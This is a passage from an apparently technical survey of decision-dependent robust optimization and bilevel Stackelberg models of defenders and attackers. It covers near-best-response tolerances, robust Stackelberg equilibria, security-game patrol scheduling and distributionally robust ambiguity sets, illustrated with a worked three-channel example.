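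Stein and Still (2000), in *On generalized semi-infinite optimization and bilevel optimization*, had made the same translation for semi-infinite programs. They also identified why these programs are easier than general bilevel programs. When the follower's objective is the leader's own constraint, the leader needs to know only how large the violation can get, not which response produces it. The rate at which the follower's response changes with $x$ therefore drops out of the equations for an optimal decision. A leader facing a follower with other aims does need to know the response. Even if the defender knows that the attacker can earn 5.2 when B is hard, it can't work out the damage without also knowing that the spare effort goes to C.

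The translation requires that each $U_i(x)$ is non-empty, closed and bounded, and that $h_i$ is continuous in $u_i$. Goerigk and colleagues show what goes wrong otherwise with the problem of minimizing $x$ subject to

$$-ux \le 1 \quad \text{for all } u \text{ with } -2 < u < 2.$$

At $x = -1/2$ the constraint is $u/2 \le 1$, which holds for every $u$ below 2. Any smaller $x$ violates it for some $u$ close to 2, so the robust optimum is $-1/2$. In the bilevel version, the follower facing $x = -1/2$ tries to make $u$ as large as possible, but $u$ can approach 2 without reaching it, so the follower has no best response. A decision is feasible in a bilevel program only if a best response to it exists. Here only $x = 0$ qualifies, where all values of $u$ tie, so the bilevel optimum is 0. If the set includes its endpoints, the follower picks $u = 2$ and both versions give $-1/2$.

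An unbounded set causes the same failure. In another of their examples, the follower tries to maximize $-x/u$ over all $u \ge 1$, and for positive $x$ it can keep increasing $u$ without reaching a maximum. The robust optimum is 2 and the bilevel answer is again 0. A modeller who plans to use bilevel methods should write caps as "at most 2" rather than "less than 2", and give every uncertain quantity an upper limit. The mistake is easy to overlook because the program still returns an answer, even though it has excluded good decisions.

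If $U(x)$ is empty, $x$ looks perfectly safe in the robust problem but is infeasible in the bilevel version, because the follower has no response. Stein and Still therefore assume that $U(x)$ is nonempty for every relevant $x$.

They also give an example in which the set jumps. The leader wants $x$ to be as large as possible, up to 1, while $x + y \le 0$ must hold for every $y$ in $Y(x)$. This set contains only 0 when $x$ is negative, but it is the interval from 0 to 2 when $x \ge 0$. The leader can therefore choose any negative $x$ but not 0 itself, so no best decision exists. A similar problem can arise if a new threat appears at full strength once the defender's exposure reaches some threshold. The linear limits of the previous section avoid this problem because they move continuously with a continuous decision.

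A second translation does not require closed and bounded sets. Goerigk and colleagues give the follower a constant objective, which makes every point of $U(x)$ a best response, and assume the leader is pessimistic. The leader then has to guard against the whole set, exactly as in robust optimization, and the example with the open interval gives $-1/2$ again. A worst-case model can therefore describe a defender who knows nothing about what the attacker wants, as well as one facing a malicious attacker. Som and colleagues show that, with a fixed set, the worst-case solution is also a pessimistic Stackelberg solution if the follower maximizes the leader's loss and that maximum exists.

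### From a bilevel program to a robust problem

In the other direction, Goerigk and colleagues write an optimistic bilevel program as a decision-dependent robust problem. In the notation used here, it reads

$$\min_{x,u}\ \ell(x,u) \quad \text{s.t.} \quad u \in U(x), \qquad g(x,u) \ge g(x,v) \ \text{ for all } v \in U(x).$$

The leader now proposes the follower's response together with its own decision. The last constraint requires that the follower have no better alternative. It is a robust constraint because it must hold for every $v$ in $U(x)$. Here $U(x)$ contains the alternatives available to the follower, and nothing in the problem is uncertain in the everyday sense.

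With B hardened and the original gains, the defender would like to propose no attack. The constraint rules that out because the attacker would earn nothing when it could earn 5.2. It also rules out an attack of 1 on C, which earns 5. Only an attack of 0.2 on B and 0.8 on C satisfies the constraint, and it causes damage of 4.0. If several responses tie for the attacker, the leader proposes the one it likes best, so the translation produces the optimistic version.

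If the follower's options do not depend on $x$, the robust problem has a fixed uncertainty set. A model can therefore include an attacker with its own aims, an attacker whose options change with $x$, or one with both features. *The complexity landscape of robust (integer) linear programming* (Poss, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) uses the link between robust and bilevel optimization to give a new proof that linear bilevel programs belong to NP, the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution.

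The pessimistic version is harder to translate. An optimistic leader needs to exhibit only one best response and compare it with the alternatives. A pessimistic leader has to guard against every best response but not against other responses, so it needs an uncertainty set that contains the best responses and nothing else. To write that set down, Goerigk and colleagues use the follower's optimal-value function, which gives the most that the follower can gain after each decision:

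$$\chi(x) = \max_{v \in U(x)} g(x,v), \qquad S(x) = \{\,u \in U(x) : g(x,u) \ge \chi(x)\,\}.$$

Without the threshold $\chi(x)$, the set would grow back to the whole of $U(x)$ and the follower's aims would drop out of the model.

However, $\chi(x)$ is the answer to an optimization problem and usually has no formula. For linear problems, and for convex ones under an extra condition, strong duality gives a way around this. The follower's maximization has a paired minimization problem, called the dual, with the same optimal value, and the modeller can put the dual's constraints into the model instead of $\chi(x)$. With B hardened, the optimal dual variables are 5 for the limit on total attack and 1 for B's cap. The dual's optimal value is therefore 5 × 1 + 1 × 0.2 = 5.2, which is the attacker's best gain.

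Goerigk and colleagues suspected that translations of this kind cannot avoid value functions or similar optimality conditions in general, but they did not prove it. For pessimistic programs there is in fact a way round, which Stein and Zemkoho describe in their survey of existing methods. The leader chooses a reference response $z$ as well as $x$, and guards against everything that the follower likes at least as much as $z$:

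$$\min_{x \in X,\ z \in U(x)}\ \max_{u \in U(x):\ g(x,u) \ge g(x,z)} \ell(x,u).$$

The leader wants the set in the inner problem to be as small as possible, which happens when $z$ is one of the follower's best responses, because then only the best responses remain. In the tied example with B hardened, a reference response that earns nothing allows every possible attack and gives damage of 10, while one that earns 5.2 gives the correct pessimistic figure of 9.6. The result is a decision-dependent robust problem with no value function, in which the decision is the pair $(x,z)$.

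Stein and Zemkoho then derive a single-level version without a value function or complementarity conditions, the either-or rules that make many bilevel reformulations awkward to solve. They suggest that pessimistic programs need not be harder than optimistic ones, contrary to the field's usual view.

So either kind of model can express the other, at least under mild conditions. In practice, a modeller can write an ordinary robust problem, which assumes that the adversary's only aim is to hurt the defender, without considering whether that assumption is true. Writing a bilevel program requires the modeller to decide what the adversary's objective is.

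### When moving first is an advantage

Games in which the follower wants only to hurt the leader, but has options that depend on the leader's move, fall between the fixed-set worst case and the general bilevel program. Tsaknakis, Hong and Zhang (2021), in *Minimax Problems with Coupled Linear Constraints*, point out that these games are narrower than general Stackelberg games because the players' interests are strictly opposed. They are also wider in one respect, since the usual Stackelberg game gives the follower the same options whatever the leader does. In one of their applications, an adversary floods a network's links with traffic, and the regular user has to route its goods through the remaining capacity.

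With fixed sets, moving first is never an advantage in a game of strictly opposed interests. This is the max-min inequality:

$$\max_{u}\min_{x}\ \ell(x,u)\ \le\ \min_{x}\max_{u}\ \ell(x,u).$$

The disc example followed this rule, but the inequality can fail when one player's move limits the other's. Tsaknakis and colleagues take the loss $x^2 - u^2$, with $x$ and $u$ between 0 and 1, and require that $x + u = 1$. If the defender moves first, it picks $x = 0$, which forces $u = 1$ and gives a loss of $-1$. If the attacker moves first, it picks $u = 0$, which forces $x = 1$ and gives a loss of 1. Each player does better by going first because the first move determines the second. The inequality holds in other examples, and there is no general rule for telling which case applies.

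Goktas and Greenwald (2021), in *Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games*, conclude that such problems have to be treated as sequential games. In a simultaneous game, both players would have to choose at once while respecting limits that depend on each other's choices. The sequential version also suits a defender whose safeguards are in place before the attack begins.

Their main example also shows how a defender can go wrong by ignoring its influence on the attacker's options. The loss is $x^2 + u + 1$, both numbers lie between $-1$ and 1, and the attacker must respect $u \le -x$. The attacker's best response is $u = -x$, so the worst-case loss is

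$$V(x) = x^2 - x + 1,$$

which is smallest at $x = 1/2$, where it equals 3/4. A defender who adjusts $x$ step by step while treating the attacker's current response as given sees a slope of $2x$. With the step size in the example, it jumps back and forth between $x$ and $-x$, for an average of 0, where the loss is 1. The true slope is $2x - 1$. The missing $-1$ is the benefit of shrinking the attacker's options, which is the bottom line in the earlier decomposition of the change in worst-case loss.

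Goktas and Greenwald correct the slope by adding a term for each limit on the follower. Each term is the value to the follower of relaxing that limit, multiplied by the rate at which the decision moves the limit. With this correction, their methods find the solution in polynomial time if $V$ is convex and some further conditions hold. Their follow-up, *Gradient Descent Ascent in Min-Max Stackelberg Games* (2022), shows that letting both players adjust at the same time without the correction can lead them away from the solution even when they start there.

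The requirement that $V$ be convex is demanding. Tsaknakis and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard in general, even when the loss is convex in $x$ and concave in $u$, the condition that makes ordinary min-max problems easy. In their example, the loss is $x^2 - \tfrac12 xu - 4u^2$ with the constraint $x = 2u$. Substituting $u = x/2$ gives $V(x) = -x^2/4$, which is concave.

Poss and colleagues show more precisely when robust linear problems become hard. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if decisions are continuous and the uncertainty set is fixed and defined by linear constraints. If the coefficients in those constraints may depend on the decision, the problem becomes as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. With bounded integer decisions, the problem is NP-complete whether or not the set is fixed. So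 for a defender choosing which safeguards to switch on, letting the set depend on that choice does not move the problem into a harder complexity class.

The modeller also has to decide which player a limit binds. Stein and Still give an example in which both players want $x + y$ to be large, the follower controls $y$ between 0 and 4, and $x + 2y \le 8$ must hold. If the limit binds the leader, the follower chooses $y = 4$ regardless, the leader has to choose $x = 0$, and the total is 4. If it binds the follower, the leader chooses $x = 8$, the follower has to choose $y = 0$, and the total is 8. Stein and Still prove that shifting a limit from the leader to the follower never hurts the leader. So if the modeller puts a limit into $U(x)$ that attackers are free to ignore, the defender's position will look better than it is.

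### Choosing what to assume about the attacker

The best responses in $S(x)$ all belong to $U(x)$, so for every decision the optimistic loss is at most the pessimistic loss, which is at most the worst-case loss. The worst-case loss is therefore an upper bound on the defender's loss whatever the attacker wants, provided that $U(x)$ is right. The drawback is that the defender also prepares for attacks that nobody has a reason to carry out.

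Even hostile attackers can differ in how far they will go. Goerigk and colleagues compare two models of a problem where the defender can take a precaution that costs 1. Without it, the adversary can make a move that leaves no workable response. In the two-stage robust model, the adversary counts this as a complete success, so the defender must take the precaution. In the corresponding three-level model, the adversary has to leave some workable response, so the defender can skip the precaution and incur no cost. Goerigk and colleagues liken the first adversary to nature, which is indifferent to the defender's needs, and the second to a business competitor who does not want the market to collapse because it trades there too. A criminal who lives off a service may likewise want it to keep running, unlike a saboteur.

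Several attackers with different aims raise a further difficulty if one's gain depends on what the others do. Aussel, Salas and Schmidt (2026), in *Are Single-Leader-Multi-Follower Problems Particular Cases of Bilevel Optimization?*, prove that the optimistic version of such a problem is equivalent to a bilevel program with one follower. The pessimistic version corresponds to a program with three levels, which is harder under standard assumptions in complexity theory. With one follower, the optimistic and pessimistic versions do not differ in this way. A cautious defender therefore has a computational reason, besides simplicity, to model its attackers as one where the evidence allows.

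In the three-channel example, a defender who hardens A against a profit-seeking attacker suffers damage of 8, when hardening B would have limited it to 4. A defender who hardens B against a malicious attacker suffers 10, when hardening A would have limited it to 8.4. If $p$ is the probability that the attacker is malicious, the expected damage is $4 + 6p$ with B hardened and $8 + 0.4p$ with A hardened. Hardening B is better on average as long as $p$ is below 5/7, or about 71%. A defender who could not survive damage of 10 would harden A even if $p$ were much lower.

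The defender needs to know only the order of the attacker's gains, because their exact sizes don't affect the attack. The choice between hardening A and hardening B depends on whether the attacker prefers C to A. If it does, hardening B holds the damage to 4.0 or less, and hardening A never does better. If the attacker prefers A to C, hardening B leads to damage of at least 9.6, while hardening A keeps it to 8.4 or less. The most useful evidence would therefore be which target attackers choose when they find B closed.

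## Allowing for attackers who respond imperfectly

The bilevel programs of the previous section assume that the attacker always finds its best response, however small the advantage over the next one. Real attackers misjudge what a target is worth, see only part of the defence, or stop looking once they have found something good enough. A defender can allow for all of this by guarding against every response that comes close to the best. For a tolerance $\delta \ge 0$, the near-best response set is

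$$R_\delta(x) = \{\,u \in U(x) : g(x,u) \ge \chi(x) - \delta\,\},$$

where $\chi(x)$ is again the most that the attacker can gain after decision $x$. The leader then solves

$$\min_{x \in X}\ \max_{u \in R_\delta(x)} \ell(x,u).$$

This is a decision-dependent robust problem with $R_\delta(x)$ as its uncertainty set. The set can change with $x$ even if the attacker's options do not, because the decision can affect what the attacker gains from each option. Besançon, Anjos and Brotcorne (2019), in *Near-optimal robust bilevel optimization*, describe the problem this way and interpret $\delta$ as an uncertainty budget in the units of the follower's payoff.

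At $\delta = 0$, only the best responses remain, which gives the pessimistic Stackelberg problem. *Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization* (Wiesemann, Tsoukalas and colleagues, 2013) had already put that problem in a robust form, with constraints that must hold for every optimal response of the follower. When $\delta$ is at least the difference between the attacker's best and worst payoffs, $R_\delta(x)$ equals $U(x)$ and the problem is the ordinary worst case. Between these values, raising $\delta$ only adds responses, so the loss from any decision can rise but not fall.

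### The three-channel example with a tolerance

If the defender hardens B, the attacker's best response is 0.2 on B and 0.8 on C. Moving effort from C to A lowers the attacker's payoff by 3 per unit and raises the damage by 7 per unit. An attacker willing to give up $\delta$ of its payoff can move $\delta/3$ units, so the damage is $4 + \tfrac73\delta$. At $\delta = 2.4$ all of the 0.8 has moved and the damage is 9.6. Beyond that, the attacker can only move effort from B to A, which lowers its payoff by 4 per unit and raises the damage by 2 per unit, until the damage reaches 10 at $\delta = 3.2$.

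If the defender hardens A, the attacker's best response is to put everything into B. The attacker can move effort to A at the same rate, so the loss is $8 + 0.5\delta$ until A reaches its cap, and 8.4 after that.

| Tolerance $\delta$ | None or C hardened | A hardened | B hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 8.5 | 8.4 | 6.33 |
| 2 | 9 | 8.4 | 8.67 |
| 3.2 | 9.6 | 8.4 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 8.4 | 10 |

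Hardening B is best until $\delta$ reaches about 1.89, where $4 + \tfrac73\delta = 8.4$, and hardening A is best after that. Hardening A is therefore the better choice only if an attacker who finds B closed is willing to give up more than about 36% of the 5.2 it could earn.

With an exact attacker, the defender needed to know only the order of the attacker's gains, but now their sizes matter too. If A were worth 4 per unit to the attacker instead of 2, the order would be the same, but moving from C to A would reduce the attacker's gain by only 1 per unit. The loss with B hardened would then rise by 7 for each unit of tolerance, and the switch to A would come at $\delta \approx 0.63$.

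The loss also depends on whether the attacker can split its effort. If it has to keep the spare 0.8 together, the loss with B hardened stays at 4.0 until the tolerance reaches 2.4, then jumps to 9.6.

### Why exact best responses are a fragile assumption

*Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) gives a small game in which the leader's payoff depends heavily on how the follower breaks a tie. The leader commits to playing $a$ with probability $p$ and $b$ otherwise, and the follower then plays $c$ or $d$. The follower earns $p$ from $c$ and $2(1-p)$ from $d$. The leader earns $1+p$ if the follower plays $c$ and $3+p$ if it plays $d$. The leader therefore raises $p$ as far as it can while $d$ is still a best response, which gives $p = 2/3$ and a payoff of 3.67. At that point the follower is indifferent between $c$ and $d$, and if it plays $c$ the leader gets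 only 1.67.

In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove that this is the normal case for games with finitely many actions. They call an optimal commitment unstable if the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. If both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the optimal commitment is unique and is either a stable single action or an unstable random mixture. As in the small game, if the follower strictly preferred its response to a mixture, the leader could adjust the mixture slightly further in its own favor, so the mixture would not be optimal.

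The drop in payoff is also usually not negligible. When the leader's payoffs are drawn uniformly between $-W$ and $W$, the probability that the optimum is a mixture with a drop below a fixed amount falls at least as fast as $1/W$ as $W$ grows.

Bulinski and colleagues trace game theorists' standard defence of the optimistic assumption to von Stengel and Zamir. In almost every game, the leader can move its commitment slightly away from the tie, so that the desired response is strictly better for the follower, and lose almost nothing. That works against an exact follower, but close to the tie a follower can still do great harm while giving up very little of its own payoff. With a tolerance of $\delta$, the leader in the small game has to lower $p$ to $(2-\delta)/3$, which reduces its payoff to $3.67 - \delta/3$. Once $\delta$ exceeds 2, no commitment makes $c$ bad enough for the follower to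 rule it out, and the leader's payoff drops from 3 to 2.

The same reasoning applies to the tied three-channel example, where the defender could pay $t$ to lower the attacker's gain on A by $t$ and no best payment existed. An attacker with tolerance $\delta$ can move $\delta/t$ units from C to A, as long as that is no more than 0.8. With B hardened, the defender's total cost is

$$4 + t + \frac{7\delta}{t},$$

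which is smallest at $t = \sqrt{7\delta}$, where it equals $4 + 2\sqrt{7\delta}$. A best payment now exists. The tolerance is also expensive, since at $\delta = 0.01$, about 0.2% of what the attacker can earn, the total is 4.53.

*A Diagnostic Framework for Implementation Risk in Bilevel Decision Problems* (Yu, 2026) also has a square-root bound, but for a different reason. Suppose that the follower has one best response, that its payoff falls by at least $\mu$ times the squared distance from that response, and that the leader's loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Every response within the tolerance $\delta$ then lies within $\sqrt{\delta/\mu}$ of the best one, and the leader's losses over all of them differ by at most $2L\sqrt{\delta/\mu}$. If the follower's payoff falls no faster than this near its peak, a small tolerance allows a much larger change in the response. With $\mu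 = 1$, a follower that gives up only 0.01 of its payoff can move its response by 0.1. In the three-channel example, the attacker's gain falls linearly instead, so the loss rises linearly with the tolerance.

Several attackers who affect one another's payoffs add a further uncertainty. Even attackers who respond exactly may have more than one equilibrium, meaning a combination of choices from which none of them gains by deviating alone. In *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader*, Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026) give a game in which the leader loses its two followers' combined earnings. If the leader chooses decision A, the followers can settle on earning 2 each or 3 each. If it chooses B, they can settle on 1 each or 100 each. An optimistic leader chooses B, expecting to lose 2, but may lose 200, while a cautious leader chooses A and loses at most 6.

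In another of their examples, an arbitrarily small tolerance changes the leader's payoff. Two followers share a payoff that approaches 1 as both increase their effort but never reaches it. The only exact equilibrium is for both to do nothing, and a leader who plans for that expects a payoff of 4. But for any positive tolerance, very high effort by both is close enough to an equilibrium, and as the tolerance shrinks to zero, the leader's payoff approaches a limit of at most 1. Li and colleagues therefore define the leader's value as this limit rather than the payoff at zero tolerance. That seems the right choice here, since the exact model assumes that both followers will accept earning nothing when they could earn almost 1.

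### Robust Stackelberg equilibria

*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) studies the near-best set in games where the leader can randomize and the follower picks one of $n$ actions. It defines a $\delta$-robust Stackelberg equilibrium as a commitment that maximizes the leader's payoff against the near-best action that is worst for the leader, together with that action. The definition doesn't depend on whether the follower misreads the commitment, fails to find its best action, or has payoffs slightly different from those in the model.

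Gan and colleagues include in the near-best set only actions worth strictly more than the best payoff minus $\delta$. In the small game, action $c$ is worth exactly $\delta$ less than $d$ at $p = (2-\delta)/3$. If the set included $c$ there, the leader would have to make $p$ slightly smaller to exclude it, and no best $p$ would exist. The strict inequality excludes $c$ at that point. They prove that, with this definition, an equilibrium exists in every finite game for every positive $\delta$. When attacks vary continuously, as in the three-channel example, it is more convenient to replace "strictly more than" with "at least", because otherwise the attacker could get ever closer to the worst attack without reaching it.

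As $\delta$ grows, the leader's payoff falls from at most its optimistic Stackelberg value to its worst-case value. How fast it falls depends on what Gan and colleagues call the inducibility gap, $\kappa$. This is the largest number such that, for every follower action, the leader has a commitment under which that action gives the follower at least $\kappa$ more than any other. If all payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and $\delta < \kappa$, the leader loses at most $\delta/\kappa$ relative to the optimistic value.

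In the proof, the leader plays its ordinary optimal commitment with probability $1 - \delta/\kappa$ and, with probability $\delta/\kappa$, the commitment that most favors the response it wants. That response then leads every other by at least $\delta$, so it is the only one in the near-best set. The leader's payoff also changes continuously with $\delta$ when $\delta$ is below $\kappa$, but can jump when $\delta$ is above $\kappa$. In the small game, $\kappa$ is 1 before scaling, and the jump occurs at $\delta = 2$.

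In the three-channel example, the best decision at every tolerance is either the one for an exact attacker or the one for the worst case, but this is not true in general. Gan and colleagues construct a game in which each of those decisions gives the leader a payoff at least 1/4 lower than the robust decision does, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The robust commitment is harder to compute. With an exact follower, the leader can solve one linear program for each action it might want to induce. With a tolerance, the leader has to consider which group of the follower's $n$ actions will be near-best, and there are up to $2^n$ groups. Gan and colleagues prove that finding a commitment within $1/(2n)$ of the optimum is NP-hard. They also give an approximation method whose running time grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential. A defender who distinguishes only a handful of attacks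 can practically check all the groups.

### A method based on duality

Besançon and colleagues replace the inner maximization with its dual when the problem is linear. With B hardened in the three-channel example, let $\alpha$ be the dual variable for the limit on total attack, $\beta$ the one for B's cap and $\gamma$ the one for the requirement that the attacker earn at least $5.2 - \delta$. The dual is

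$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{\alpha,\beta,\gamma \ge 0}\quad & \alpha + 0.2\beta - (5.2-\delta)\gamma \\
\text{s.t.}\quad & \alpha - 2\gamma \ge 10, \quad \alpha + \beta - 6\gamma \ge 8, \quad \alpha - 5\gamma \ge 3.
\end{aligned}
$$

Any values that satisfy these constraints give an upper bound on the damage, so the defender needs only one such set to certify that a decision is safe enough. The values $\alpha = 44/3$, $\beta = 22/3$ and $\gamma = 7/3$ give the bound $4 + \tfrac73\delta$, which is exact up to $\delta = 2.4$. The variable $\gamma$ is the extra damage per unit of tolerance.

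However, the decision also changes B's cap and the attacker's best payoff, here 0.2 and 5.2. These multiply $\beta$ and $\gamma$, so the full model contains products of variables. Besançon and colleagues avoid the products by observing that the decision appears only in the dual's objective. The region defined by the dual's constraints therefore does not change, and its corners can be listed in advance. The three corners here give the bounds $4 + \tfrac73\delta$, $8.4 + 0.5\delta$ and 10. The damage is below a given limit if at least one of these bounds is. The model becomes a mixed-integer linear program that selects a corner for each of the leader's constraints.

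They tested the method on 100 problems adapted from a public library. In 57 of them, the ordinary optimistic solution violated a constraint at the smallest tolerance tried, the larger of 0.05 and 1% of the follower's optimal value. Among 1,000 small random problems, the number with no acceptable decision rose from 366 at a tolerance of 0.01 to 595 at 1 and 676 at 12. Where a solution still existed, the leader's objective value worsened only slightly.

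That last result is less reassuring than it looks because the version they tested protects the leader's constraints against near-best responses, but not the leader's cost. It evaluates the cost at whichever of the attacker's best responses suits the leader most, and damage from an attack usually belongs in the cost. Besançon and colleagues show how to protect the cost as well, by moving it into a constraint. In the three-channel example, this raises the optimal loss from 4 to 8.4.

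The version with products ran out of time or memory on all but the small problems. The version with corners averaged 0.2 seconds on the small problems it solved, about three and a half minutes on those with ten variables per player, and 15 minutes on the library problems. The number of corners limits how large a problem this version can handle.

### Earlier security games

In a security game, a defender commits to a random pattern of patrols, and an attacker observes the pattern before choosing a target. Los Angeles International Airport began scheduling patrols with such a model in 2007, which assumed that attackers always choose the target that is best for them. Pita and colleagues wrote a program that also allows for choices that are nearly best for the attacker, and guards against whichever of these would hurt the defender most. It can also correct for anchoring, the tendency of people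 with little information to treat all possibilities as equally likely.

Pita and colleagues compared six ways of choosing the patrols in four settings based on the airport, with 218 people playing the attacker in 2,960 games. The version that combined both ideas earned the defender significantly more than the existing method. Simple baselines, such as a uniformly random patrol, sometimes beat the existing method too. These results are good evidence against assuming exact responses, but weaker evidence for the near-best set by itself, because Pita and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to anchoring and their subjects were volunteers in an experiment.

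In *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games* (2022), Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus list security games with other kinds of uncertainty, in which the defender knows only an interval for each of the attacker's payoffs or does not know how much the attacker dislikes risk. They also argue that worst-case reasoning fails when several defenders protect different targets. The worst attack for one defender may be harmless to another, so if each plans for its own worst case, they plan for attacks that cannot all happen. They instead assign probabilities to the attacker's choices, with little probability on any target the attacker values much less than its best option.

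### Choosing the tolerance

The obvious objection to near-best sets is that $\delta$ has no natural value. It is measured in the units of the attacker's payoff, so a tolerance of 1 may be large in one game and trivial in another. Mutzari and colleagues accept that the right value depends on the game. The modeller also still has to know the attacker's payoffs, and in more detail than if the attacker always chose a best response.

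Sensitivity analysis answers much of the first complaint. The defender in the three-channel example doesn't need to know $\delta$, only whether it is above or below 1.89. The radius of near-optimal feasibility, as Besançon and colleagues call it, is also useful. It is the largest tolerance at which some decision still satisfies every constraint. If the defender cannot accept damage above 7.5, the radius is 1.5, which hardening B achieves. It is wise to check tolerances slightly above the one that seems right. *Optimization frameworks and sensitivity analysis of Stackelberg mean-field games* (2022) studies a leader who faces a very large population of near-rational followers, and Li and colleagues note that the leader's value there can jump when the tolerance reaches a threshold. A modeller who sets $\delta$ just below such a threshold will make the leader's position look much better than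 it is.

The tolerance can also account for errors in the payoffs. If the model's figure for each channel's gain per unit is wrong by at most $\eta$, and the total attack is at most 1, the attacker's true best response is within $2\eta$ of the best in the model, so setting $\delta = 2\eta$ allows for it. This is more cautious than necessary, however. With $\eta = 1$ the tolerance is 2, and hardening A is the best choice in the table. But an attacker who responds exactly would still prefer C to A, since it gains at least 4 per unit from C and at most 3 from A. The damage with B hardened would therefore be at most 4.0, and this holds for any error below 1.5.

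A defender who doubts the payoffs, but not the attacker's competence, should therefore use a set of possible payoffs and compute the exact response to each. Beck, Ljubić and Schmidt (2022), in *A Brief Introduction to Robust Bilevel Optimization*, call doubt about the payoffs data uncertainty and doubt about the attacker's competence decision uncertainty. They also report that the shape of the payoff set can determine whether the problem is tractable. In one problem, the leader sets the capacity of a knapsack and the follower fills it with fractions of items. This problem can be solved in polynomial time if the follower's payoffs come from a finite list of scenarios, or if each payoff varies independently within an interval. If general linear inequalities link the payoffs, even evaluating one of the leader's decisions is NP-hard.

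Adding intermediate scenarios can also change the problem, although it is harmless in ordinary robust linear optimization. Suppose the attacker's gains on A, B and C are either 4, 6 and 0 or 4, 0 and 6, and no channel is hard. The attacker then chooses B or C, and the damage is at most 8. Halfway between the two scenarios, the gains are 4, 3 and 3, so the attacker would choose A and the damage would be 10.

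The two approaches can also be combined. If the gains in the original example may be wrong by 1 and the attacker also has a tolerance of $\delta$, the attacker may lose as little as 1 per unit by moving from C to A. Hardening A then becomes the better choice at $\delta \approx 0.63$, the same threshold as when A was worth 4.

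## When the decision changes probabilities

A defender who faces thousands of attackers may care more about the average damage than about the worst attacker. Suppose that 30% of the attackers in the three-channel example want only to do damage and the other 70% want money. By the earlier formulas, the average damage is 5.8 with B hardened and 8.12 with A hardened. Worst-case optimization would still favor hardening A, even if only one attacker in a million wanted only to do damage.

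The decision can also change who attacks. Suppose that, of 100 attackers, 40 profit-seekers give up when they find B closed. Total damage falls from 580 to 420, but the average over the 60 remaining attacks is 7, up from 5.8 over the original 100. A modeller who looks only at observed attacks would therefore conclude that deterrence made things worse. The model must include "no attack" as an outcome with zero damage.

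An uncertainty set cannot represent this change, because only the frequencies differ. A probability distribution that depends on the decision is the better choice when losses add up over many attacks, the defender can survive any single attack, and there is some evidence about how often each kind occurs.

### An ambiguity set and its dual

The defender rarely knows the frequencies exactly. Distributionally robust optimization therefore guards against every distribution in an ambiguity set, and the decision-dependent version lets that set change with $x$:

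$$\min_{x \in X}\ \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(x)}\ \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(x,\xi)].$$

Here $\xi$ is the random outcome and $\mathbb{E}_P$ is the average under the distribution $P$. If $\mathcal{P}(x)$ contains a single distribution, the problem is stochastic optimization with decision-dependent probabilities. If it contains every distribution on $U(x)$, the adversary can put all the probability on the worst point, which recovers the robust problem.

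One way to write $\mathcal{P}(x)$ is to bound some averages. Let the possible outcomes be $\xi^1,\dots,\xi^N$ with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_N$, and let $f$ list the quantities whose averages the modeller can bound:

$$\mathcal{P}(x) = \Big\{\, p \ge 0 : \sum_k p_k = 1,\ \ a(x) \le \sum_k p_k f(\xi^k) \le b(x) \Big\}.$$

Taking $f(\xi)=\xi$ bounds the mean, and an $f$ that equals 1 for one kind of attacker and 0 for the rest bounds how common that kind is. For a given $x$ the inner maximization is a linear program in $p$, so Luo and Mehrotra replace it with its dual:

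$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{x \in X,\ \eta,\ \alpha,\beta \ge 0}\quad & \eta + \beta^\top b(x) - \alpha^\top a(x) \\
\text{s.t.}\quad & \eta + (\beta-\alpha)^\top f(\xi^k) \ \ge\ \ell(x,\xi^k) \quad \text{for every } k.
\end{aligned}
$$

(They use a different sign convention, and the sign conditions in their printed theorem are reversed.) The left-hand side of the constraint is a simple function that lies above the loss at every outcome. Its average under any distribution in the set is at most the objective value, so the objective value is an upper bound on the expected loss.

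Suppose the defender hardens B, and knows that at most 30% of attackers are malicious and that at least 20% will give up. Malicious attackers, profit-seekers and those who give up cause damage of 10, 4 and 0, so the constraints are $\eta + \beta \ge 10$, $\eta \ge 4$ and $\eta - \alpha \ge 0$. The solution is $\eta = 4$, $\beta = 6$ and $\alpha = 4$, and the worst average is

$$4 + 6 \times 0.3 - 4 \times 0.2 = 5.0.$$

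The multipliers also show that the estimated share of malicious attackers matters most. Each extra percentage point of malicious attackers raises the loss by 0.06, while each extra point of attackers who give up lowers it by 0.04.

The decision enters through $a(x)$ and $b(x)$, which the dual multiplies by $\alpha$ and $\beta$. These products usually make the problem nonconvex, and Luo and Mehrotra leave it to general global optimization methods. They also assume that the list of outcomes is finite and the same for every decision, although a decision can give some outcomes zero probability.

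Another kind of ambiguity set contains all distributions within some distance of a nominal one. The usual measure is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the probability moved times the distance it moves. Raising the damage of 10% of attacks from 4 to 10 takes 0.6 units of work. Luo and Mehrotra keep the nominal distribution fixed and let the set's radius, the maximum distance allowed, depend on the decision. *Decision-dependent distributionally robust standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) does the same. This suits decisions that make outcomes harder to predict, but it is awkward for decisions that change the typical outcome.

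In *Decision-Dependent Distributionally Robust Optimization with Application to Dynamic Pricing*, Qu, Jia and You (2025) move the centre of the ball instead, estimating it for each decision by interpolating between data from decisions already tried. The radius has one part for the limited data at each tried decision and another for the gaps between those decisions. With a probability the modeller chooses, every decision's ball contains its true distribution, and the true expected cost of the chosen decision exceeds the best achievable by at most a fixed multiple of the radius.

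The guarantee requires the modeller to supply an upper limit on how fast the true distribution can change with the decision. The part of the radius due to limited data also shrinks slowly. With ten unknown quantities, halving it takes about a thousand times as much data. For a defence unlike anything tried before, the ball will be large, which seems right.

### Whether decision dependence is worth including

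Rahimian and Mehrotra tested what a modeller loses by using a fixed ambiguity set when the true distribution depends on the decision. In their first problem, a retailer chooses stock levels and prices for several products, and raising one price shifts demand to similar products. In the second, a company decides where to open facilities, and the locations affect customer demand.

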